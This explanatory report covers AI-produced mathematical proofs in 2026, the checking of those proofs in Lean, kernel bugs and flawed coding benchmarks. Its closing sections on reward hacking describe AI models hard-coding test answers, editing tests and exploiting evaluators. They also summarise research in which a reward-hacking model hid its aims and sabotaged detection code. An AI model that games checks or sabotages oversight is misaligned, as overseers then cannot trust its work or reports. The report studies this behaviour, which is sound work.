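In November 2026, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush applied a similar combination to quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes (*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*). Teams of Gemini 4 agents made some operations up to 290 times more efficient and proved the algorithms correct in Lean, according to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026). Measuring the resources an algorithm uses guides the search, while a proof rules out algorithms that use fewer resources only because they are wrong.

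### Problems without a useful score

For many problems, nobody knows how to measure whether one failed attempt is closer to success than another. In Lean, for example, the number of goals left can rise just before a proof succeeds, and a proof with one goal left may be impossible to finish. The lemmas and variants in the previous section are ways around this problem. TTT-Discover can't yet handle pass-or-fail rewards, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues call extending it to them the most important direction for future work.

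A score also usually answers only half of a mathematical question. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres shows that at least 593 fit, but showing that 594 don't fit would require a proof about every possible arrangement.

Outside mathematics, running a program may not measure what people care about. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand, because the loop must score thousands of answers automatically. Other tasks have scores that only approximate the goal. TTT-Discover improved a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, raising its benchmark score from 0.64 to 0.71 on one dataset. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the result, warned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights, which are much harder to measure. Programs can also raise their scores by exploiting a mistake in the evaluator, as the highest-scoring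 program did on one of Oved and colleagues' tasks.

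## What do the open problems solved in 2026 show?

Language models proved the Riemann hypothesis in the autumn of 2026 and settled hundreds of other questions that mathematicians had left open. Nobody knows how to score a partial proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a search that works by improving a score step by step would have no scores to guide it. People cite these results to support three claims: that models can now reach results new to everyone, that the ingredients of those results were mostly known already, and that a verifier caused the advance. Any of these could be true without the others, and testing them requires some detail about how each search ran.

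### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\Delta u+f$$

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* any outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. A proof of any one of four statements, labelled A to D, counts as a solution. Under A and B the flow stays smooth, while under C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, it can blow up. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of C and D.

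The problem is still hard when an outside force is allowed, because the force *f* must stay smooth. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and solve for the *f* that makes the equation true. But the other terms usually become infinite at the blowup, so *f* does too, and an infinite force producing an infinite speed is unsurprising. To keep *f* smooth, the other terms must cancel precisely even as they grow without limit. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up, with a core that shrinks in a way that keeps the total energy finite.

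OpenAI had been training the model behind the proof since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. Many agents ran at once, and each could message others in its group, run code and read a saved copy of the internet. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents showed that the simpler Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up without any outside force. The staff then moved agents over from the other Clay problems, put the Euler proof in their prompts and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first launch. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium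 Prize Problems* (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

Another model, GPT-6 Astra, produced the Lean proof afterwards, spending 17 hours on formalisation and verification. According to a paper that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written argument. The agents could run code, so they might have been able to use Lean during the search too. OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether they did, and it says almost nothing about how it trained the model.

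The strategy goes back to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a flow out of infinitely many smooth layers. Each new layer is a small, rapidly varying correction (Tao, 2026). The slower layers amplify it exponentially until it dominates the flow just before the blowup, and then the next layer does the same. By 2023 the pair had used this method to make a solution to a version of the Euler equations blow up, but only with a force that wasn't smooth.

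Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used several AI models to extend the method to smooth forces. They announced their Euler result 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. According to Scientific American, Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, but its Euler proof did not.

Buckmaster's statement suggested that OpenAI's staff or agents may have benefited from the work he and Alpöge had done with OpenAI's products. OpenAI denies that anyone there saw this work. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. If so, the model's training data may have included part of the route in unpublished form. If not, the agents could still have started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. Charles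 Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls those two the heroes of the story.

In November, again with heavy use of AI, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. They computed an approximate solution and proved that an exact one lies close to it. Tao (2026) describes this in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* as one of the approaches that experts had expected to work.

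### Four thousand attempts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had posed about 4,000 problems to the internal model, so the success rate was about 9 per cent (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). By OpenAI's count, 63 per cent of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27 per cent settle special cases. Only 78 are counterexamples, and most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement, so the model did more than search for counterexamples.

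OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, comparable to the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort alone.

According to Torres's summary of the press coverage, most of the results each came from a single prompt. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning. For the other 362, outsiders can't tell whether the prompt contained a useful hint.

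About 42 per cent of the results, or 156, came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI said it would add more formalisations as it obtained them, so at least those Lean proofs come after the search. Its announcement doesn't say whether Lean was used earlier. Within four days, three results had been withdrawn and 14 repaired, and it isn't clear whether Lean exposed any of those errors.

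The most important result in the release concerns the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\dots$$

which mathematicians extend to complex values of *s*. The places where it equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, they all lie in a strip where the real part of *s* is between 0 and 1. If no zero has a real part above θ, then the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^θ.

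The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all these zeros lie on the centre line of the strip, which would make θ 1/2. Until October, nobody had proved that any θ below 1 works. OpenAI's 199-page proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" gives θ = 7/8. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the prediction of that number could be off by roughly 10²¹ with θ = 7/8, compared with roughly 10¹² with θ = 1/2. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, which probably means it took much more than three hours of computing.

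### Stepanov's argument, carried over to the primes

Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it on 20 November. He had found it with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The best available guide to the ideas is his own account, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

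Alpöge calls his proof a descendant of an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. That argument applies in a simpler setting, where mathematicians proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis long ago. That version concerns how many solutions an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 has when only remainders after division by a prime *q* matter. The number of solutions differs from *q* by at most a small multiple of √*q*.

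Stepanov constructs a polynomial that is zero at every value of *x* he wants to count. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, so there are at most *D* such values. The bound is lower if each of them is a repeated zero. For example, (*x* − 3)²(*x* − 5)² has degree 4 and double zeros at 3 and 5, and a polynomial of degree 4 can have at most 4/2 = 2 double zeros. In general, if each zero has multiplicity *m*, there are at most *D*/*m*.

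A higher multiplicity also requires a polynomial of higher degree, so there is a trade-off. Leaving out constants, the bound exceeds its main term by about

$$m+\frac{q}{m}$$

For *q* = 10,000, this gives:

| Multiplicity *m* | Excess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,001 |
| 10 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 |

The best choice is *m* = √*q*. The excess is then about 2√*q*, which is the accuracy that the hypothesis requires.

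Stepanov makes a zero repeat by making the polynomial's derivatives zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no derivatives in the usual sense, so the argument doesn't carry over directly to the ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude replaced repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift takes a highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, and produces another with different symmetries. In Alpöge's account, each lift imitates multiplicity, the number of times a zero repeats, and a longer chain imitates a higher multiplicity.

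Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes and their powers up to *X*, or 1,000 lifts when *X* is a million. That matches the best multiplicity in Stepanov's argument, with *X* in place of *q*, and Alpöge asks "what else could it be?" He still expects the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, presumably because few would think of applying such heavy machinery a thousand times in a row.

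Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting by analogy with a toy problem that already contained two different ideas worth combining. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He works for Anthropic and may be inclined to credit Claude generously, but doing so means giving up much of his own credit. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs under that name, says he is sure that Alpöge's success reflects both his skill with AI systems and access to better models and more computing power, but he doesn't know how much each contributed.

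Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with a "Stepanov determinant" from OpenAI's release and ends on 16 November. So a mathematician noticed an idea in one company's AI-generated results and developed it with another company's model. By then, the literature such a model could draw on included recent work by other models.

The finished proof exists only in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the next day that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. It is unclear how much Lean guided the work before the proof was complete. Anthropic has not disclosed how it trained the internal model.

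### A five-page counterexample

A much shorter proof followed in early December. An operator here is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector and respects addition and scaling. A rotation of ordinary space moves most vectors but maps its axis to itself, so the axis is an invariant subspace. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions (two or more), every operator has an invariant subspace other than the zero vector and the whole space. The invariant subspace problem asks whether this is still true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where a vector can be an endless list of numbers whose squares have a finite sum.

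The shift operator moves every number in a list one place along, so (*a*, *b*, *c*, …) becomes (0, *a*, *b*, …). It has no axis, because it maps no single direction to itself. But the lists that begin with 0 form an invariant subspace, because shifting one of them gives another list that begins with 0.

The problem concerns only operators that stretch vectors by at most some fixed factor, and only closed subspaces, which contain the limits of their own convergent sequences. If the subspaces didn't have to be closed, the answer would easily be yes. For any nonzero vector *v*, the finite linear combinations of *v*, *Tv*, *T*²*v* and so on form a subspace that the operator *T* maps into itself, and this subspace never fills the whole space.

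Claude constructed an operator whose only closed invariant subspaces are the two trivial ones. It did this by coupling blocks of small shifts, according to *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, a site that independently checks computer proofs. The paper is five pages long, which Antipov (2026) emphasises in the headline of a report, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. Its Lean version has 3,753 lines, about 4,500 times fewer than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

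The release credits an internal Claude model with the argument. Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation. The Lean proof came out with the paper on 2 December, but Anthropic has not said how the search worked, how long it took, or whether Claude used Lean to find the construction.

Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators like this in the 1980s, but in Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles. For Hilbert spaces, two preprints from 2023, one by Enflo, claimed the opposite of what Claude proved. If Claude's training text included them, it contained wrong answers to this question. Lean's check doesn't depend on what the training text contains, and neither does the check on the factors of 8,051 in the opening section.

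### Old ingredients in new combinations

All four cases include results that were new to everyone. The only serious doubt about priority concerns Navier–Stokes, where the dispute is over credit for the method, since nobody had a proof before September. Alessandro Masullo had been writing a 940-page human proof of the Riemann hypothesis for years, but readers reported problems in it within hours of its release, and his argument is completely different from Alpöge's. The October collection still has more than 200 full solutions by OpenAI's count, after excluding withdrawals and partial solutions.

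The evidence on originality is strongest for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis because specialists have examined that proof in detail. It needed no new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, some of whose techniques the proof uses, called it a "surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech and colleagues note that the paper presenting the proof also proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes), but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

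An earlier OpenAI proof in quantum computing is similar. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his 2016 paper stopped. He says it gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that specialists in two other fields probably know "in some collective fashion". He had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier without much progress.

These descriptions fit the second sense of "beyond", a new combination of known skills, but the results are not minor. Calegari writes in his October notes on the release, quoted by Leech and colleagues, that everyone had expected a theorem this strong to come only with a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Experts had therefore misjudged which theorems could be proved with the tools they already had. A shortage of time alone can't easily explain this, because number theorists had worked on the problem for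 over 160 years.

The October proof about Hilbert's tenth problem avoided an obstacle in a similar way. The problem, in the version the proof addresses, is whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. The version for whole numbers was settled in 1970, but the version for fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula for picking out the whole numbers among the fractions. The model's proof does not need such a formula. It does rely on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

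The Riemann proof is much harder to judge. On a first look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and automorphic forms. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio likewise found that it drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In March, Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, as Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. So far, the proof looks more like a new connection. The chain of √*X* theta lifts may be a new idea in its own right, since Stepanov's argument doesn't show what should replace a derivative. Williams considers the proof too long and rough for anyone to tell yet.

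Tao ranked the November results from most to least "digested", with the Euler proof first, because people can read it, and the Riemann proof last. Before the September announcements, he had worried that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances (Tao, 2026). The problem matters less for weather forecasts, which already work well, than for the methods people develop while trying to solve it.

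Calegari is less troubled by a proof that nobody understands. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge himself did not fully understand. Calegari replies that a proof used to come with an understanding of it, but the two are now separate. He first compared Alpöge to someone finding a book and taking it off the shelf in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that holds every possible book. After a reader objected, he agreed that this wording suggested too little agency. The objection seems right, because such a library also holds every false proof, and finding the correct one is nearly all of the work.

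### Did parrots prove it?

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, answered the best-known sceptical phrase with irony in the title of his post. In it, Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, doesn't argue against the phrase at any length. He evidently thinks that the result does so by itself. (Some readers missed the irony and complained that he was insulting the models.)

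His joke works against people who use the phrase to mean that a model can only repeat what it has read, but Bender, Gebru and colleagues made a different claim in 2021, that a model trained only on text has no access to meaning. A correct proof doesn't settle that claim, because Lean checks the form of a proof, not whether the person or program that wrote it understood it. They also described the models' output as "haphazardly" stitched together. Dunn's "synthesis of well-known ideas" is a kind of stitching too, but "haphazardly" no longer fits, because nobody could write 199 pages of number theory that way.

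### How much did a verifier contribute?

A verifier can help train the model before a search, reject bad steps during it, or confirm the result afterward.

Formal verification's value is easiest to see after a proof has been written. A referee who read 50 pages of the Riemann proof's written version every day would need almost 14 years to finish it. Aaronson notes that, as of 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. The three October withdrawals alone would be weak evidence that Lean makes a difference. About 58 per cent of the results had no complete Lean proof, so even if Lean made no difference, all three withdrawals would come from that group about one time in five (0.58³ ≈ 0.20).

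The four cases give very different evidence about the part a verifier played during the search. In OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes, Lean came after the proof. The same is true in Anthropic's August account of a smaller result about the zeta function, where its mathematicians examined what Claude had found while another employee and Claude formalised it in Lean. The clearest evidence comes from the October results, about 216 of which came without a complete Lean proof. Unless all of those are wrong, a model can find a new theorem without Lean ever having accepted the finished argument.

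Some method was still needed to pick those 372 problems out of the 4,000 attempts, but the October announcement doesn't identify it. Another model may have graded the proofs, as in DeepSeekMath-V2. The withdrawals and repairs suggest that the selection was good but imperfect.

The Riemann proof is the best candidate for a search that needed Lean. If a model wrote 999,999 out of every million lines correctly, a draft of 17 million lines would contain about 17 mistakes, and the chance of it containing none would be about 4 in 100 million. Somebody or something had to find and fix those mistakes, and Lean is the only part of the process that could have checked every line. This is evidence that Lean helped assemble the proof, but not that it led to the idea of chaining theta lifts, which Alpöge attributes to a toy problem and his conversations with Claude. The invariant subspace proof is short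 enough for people to check by hand, so Lean may have only made them more confident that it was correct.

Verifiers could still have contributed during training. The models behind all four cases are internal, and neither company has said how much reinforcement learning they went through, on which problems, or with which checkers. Much of their ability may come from millions of rewards from Lean, stored answers or unit tests, or it may come from better text, larger networks or learned graders. The results fit all of these explanations equally well, so they can't show that a verifier caused the advance.

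The results do show, more narrowly, that many answers new to everyone were within the trained model's effective support, since ChatGPT Pro took three hours per result and had a success rate of 9 per cent. OpenAI is well placed to test whether the base model could also reach them, as the pass@k studies do for competition problems. It has the list of 4,000 problems and, presumably, the base model from before reinforcement learning. It could give that model the same computing budget and count how many of the 372 it solves. Outsiders can't run the same test with a newer model, because the solutions have been public since October and will be in its training text.

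## How can a check pass when the answer is wrong?

The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, so almost everyone who believes it is trusting a computer that accepted it. Eight days before its release, Kevin Buzzard published a guide to judging such claims on his blog, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He lists four questions to ask about any Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it:

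1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

### The wrong statement

One of Buzzard's examples is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which amounts to this:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (h : 3 ≤ n) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := by sorry
```

Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, but the mistake does little harm because nobody can replace the `sorry` with a proof.

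A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to exclude zero by adding the condition *abc* > 0, but types *abc* < 0. A product of natural numbers is never negative, so the condition never holds. The theorem is then trivially true, and Lean accepts a one-line proof.

Anyone who knows Lean can spot such slips in a two-line statement. But when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, the statement alone can depend on thousands of lines. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay problems, relies on over 10,000 lines in addition to Mathlib. Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library determine what the theorem's statement means.

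Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions on that list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, that group would be a counterexample, and no proof should exist. But a definition that was too broad could still go unnoticed.

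About 38 of OpenAI's 290 October theorems with Lean code fail the first question for a simpler reason, which is that the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The 290 include partial formalisations, which OpenAI's count of 156 complete proofs leaves out. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. Buzzard has no reason to expect the remaining results to fail his tests, but nobody had yet run all four on many of them.

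Even when the Lean statement is right, a pass shows only that the Lean proof is valid, not the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, along with a wrong proof. The proof factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but at *x* = 0 that product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without flagging the change, and Lean accepted the result.

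Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another, while the closest Lean version needs five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code can't confirm it. The theorem doesn't depend on the written version, but anyone who wants to reuse the paper's lemmas still has to check them.

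### Code that doesn't prove what it seems to

When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, because a Lean file can run programs while it compiles and could in theory delete his files. His machine ran out of memory during compilation. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

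A file that compiles may still prove less than it appears to, for example because it might use `sorry` or an extra axiom. In December 2025, Rute warned about a subtler problem, in which someone puts contradictory assumptions before a theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof is then worthless. He said AI systems had so far rarely exploited such quirks.

A tool called Comparator guards against this. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user provides one file with the trusted statement and `sorry` in place of a proof, another with the claimed proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator checks that the second file proves the statement in the first.

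### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Ramana Kumar used AI to help produce a Lean disproof of the conjecture, which he published on 25 July 2026. The disproof was wrong, but it contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted it.

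*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026), describes a bug that could make Lean's kernel accept a proof of False, from which any statement follows. Lean lets people define new types, and one type can occur inside the definition of another. To handle such a nested type, the kernel builds a helper type. If the nested type had a parameter that none of its components mentioned, the parameter disappeared from the helper type and the kernel never checked it. Someone could then prove False by putting an invalid expression there.

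Nanoda did check that spot. But Kumar used a week-old version, which had an unrelated bug that made it accept certain invalid expressions. The disproof put one of these expressions in the spot the kernel didn't check. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had read the report of nanoda's bug.

Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the kernel bug, because the software that prepares code for the kernel catches the invalid expression. An exploit had to use a program that sends definitions directly to the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the exploit worked even against people using Comparator. The developers had a fix an hour after receiving the report. Six days earlier, they had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026).

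Lawrence Paulson of Cambridge, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle, programmers build features such as nested types outside the kernel from a few basic rules, so a mistake in that code can't produce a false theorem. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) also questions the value of independent checkers. Paulson compares them to a spare car, towed on a trailer, that turns out to be broken too, and he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

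Two days later, de Moura reported cases that weaken this objection. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These cases show that a second checker can catch what the kernel misses, although Selsam was looking for bugs and nobody had believed the false theorems. A second checker helps only if its programmers haven't copied the kernel's mistakes. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because it follows the kernel's design closely.

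By October, Lean came with four extra checkers and a command that runs them all. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which has a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem unless set theory itself is inconsistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof rules out programming mistakes like the one in July, but not bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore also used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same method. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to exist in Rust's compiler too.

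People had worried that an AI agent might look for a kernel bug instead of finding a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he had not yet seen an agent try this unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" that made it look that way. This is one person's experience, though he is well placed to hear about such cases, and it doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model for a long time against a flawed checker.

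### Certifying the Riemann proof

All of this was in place by the time Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered Buzzard's questions one by one:

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | The proof uses Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had checked. |
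| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof. |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Volunteers wrote a separate file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof matches it. |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other programmers accepted the exported proof. |

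The statement is short enough to read. It excludes the well-understood exceptions (−2, −4, −6 and so on) and *s* = 1, where the zeta function is infinite but Lean's version still has to return a value.

The checkers worked from an export, a plain list of the definitions and proof terms that the kernel checks. It contains no programs, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with the checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the export's size as 62 gigabytes. Nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64.

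The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they didn't support one type in it, but a newer version of con-leche accepted it. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files, but passed them once Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, raised the limit. None of the checkers found an invalid step. For the proof to be wrong, each of several independent programs would need a different flaw that let the error through, and two of those programs have formal proofs of reliability.

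A formal certification of the Riemann hypothesis would establish that it is true, but wouldn't explain why. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. In his view, mathematicians learn by trying to refute a claim. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle three times soon sees why it can cross at most twice, which they wouldn't learn from reading that a computer had accepted the claim.

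### Tests that reject good code

Software rarely has a specification as exact as Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of AI programming, consists of 500 problems that people had reported in open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code and has to fix the problem. Its fix counts as working if it passes unit tests that the model can't see. Most of these tests come from the changes human programmers made at the time.

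OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. It had examined 138 of the problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4 per cent of them had serious flaws:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions. A correct fix that uses another name fails.
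- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked things that nobody had asked for. In one case, the human programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three, but the model is told about only one.
- The other 5.1 per cent had various other flaws.

These 82 problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that relied only on the descriptions would therefore probably score no higher than about 84 per cent, and the best score had already reached 80.9.

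Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the project's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Faulty tests like these can favour a model that has read the right text over one that solves the problem as described, even though a checker doesn't consult any text when it runs.

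### Tests that pass bad code

Tests also accept code that the people in charge of a project wouldn't want. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. (They accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes that the projects had in fact adopted.)

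Many of these rejections were about style, but in others the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem. So "half" is an upper estimate of how often passing code was wrong. METR also points out that the models had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Newer benchmarks are designed to measure what maintainers want. The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode in June 2026 to test whether a maintainer would actually merge a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a version that combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, including whether the change follows the project's conventions. Cognition kept the same standard in FrontierCode 2.0, released in October. In Anthropic's November comparison,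 Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, with 49.1 per cent. This standard is closer to what people want, but it loses some of the appeal of unit tests because some of the criteria require judgment.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means passing a check without doing the intended task. For example, the earlier function that adds the whole numbers from 0 to *n* has tests at 0, 1, 2 and 3. A model that can see the tests could write a program that stores the answers 0, 1, 3 and 6 and returns the right one for each input. This program passes every test but is useless for any other number. If the model can edit the tests, it can also make them easier.

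Models differ widely in how often they do such things. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates apply only to Gray Swan's scenarios, and a model may cheat much more or less in ordinary use. Still, they contrast sharply with Breitner's experience of Lean. One likely reason is that cheating in Lean requires finding a subtle bug in a small, heavily tested program, while cheating on unit tests may take only a few lines of code.

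Reward hacking can also affect how a model behaves in other situations. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. They took a pretrained model, trained it on documents that described ways to cheat, and then used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that they knew could be cheated. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and hiding its aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

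The usual safety training, based on chat conversations, made the model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. This suggests that the harm came less from the cheating itself than from what the model associated with cheating, which it must have picked up from human text. The researchers deliberately made cheating easy to discover, so the experiment shows that these effects can happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

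### How many errors can training survive?

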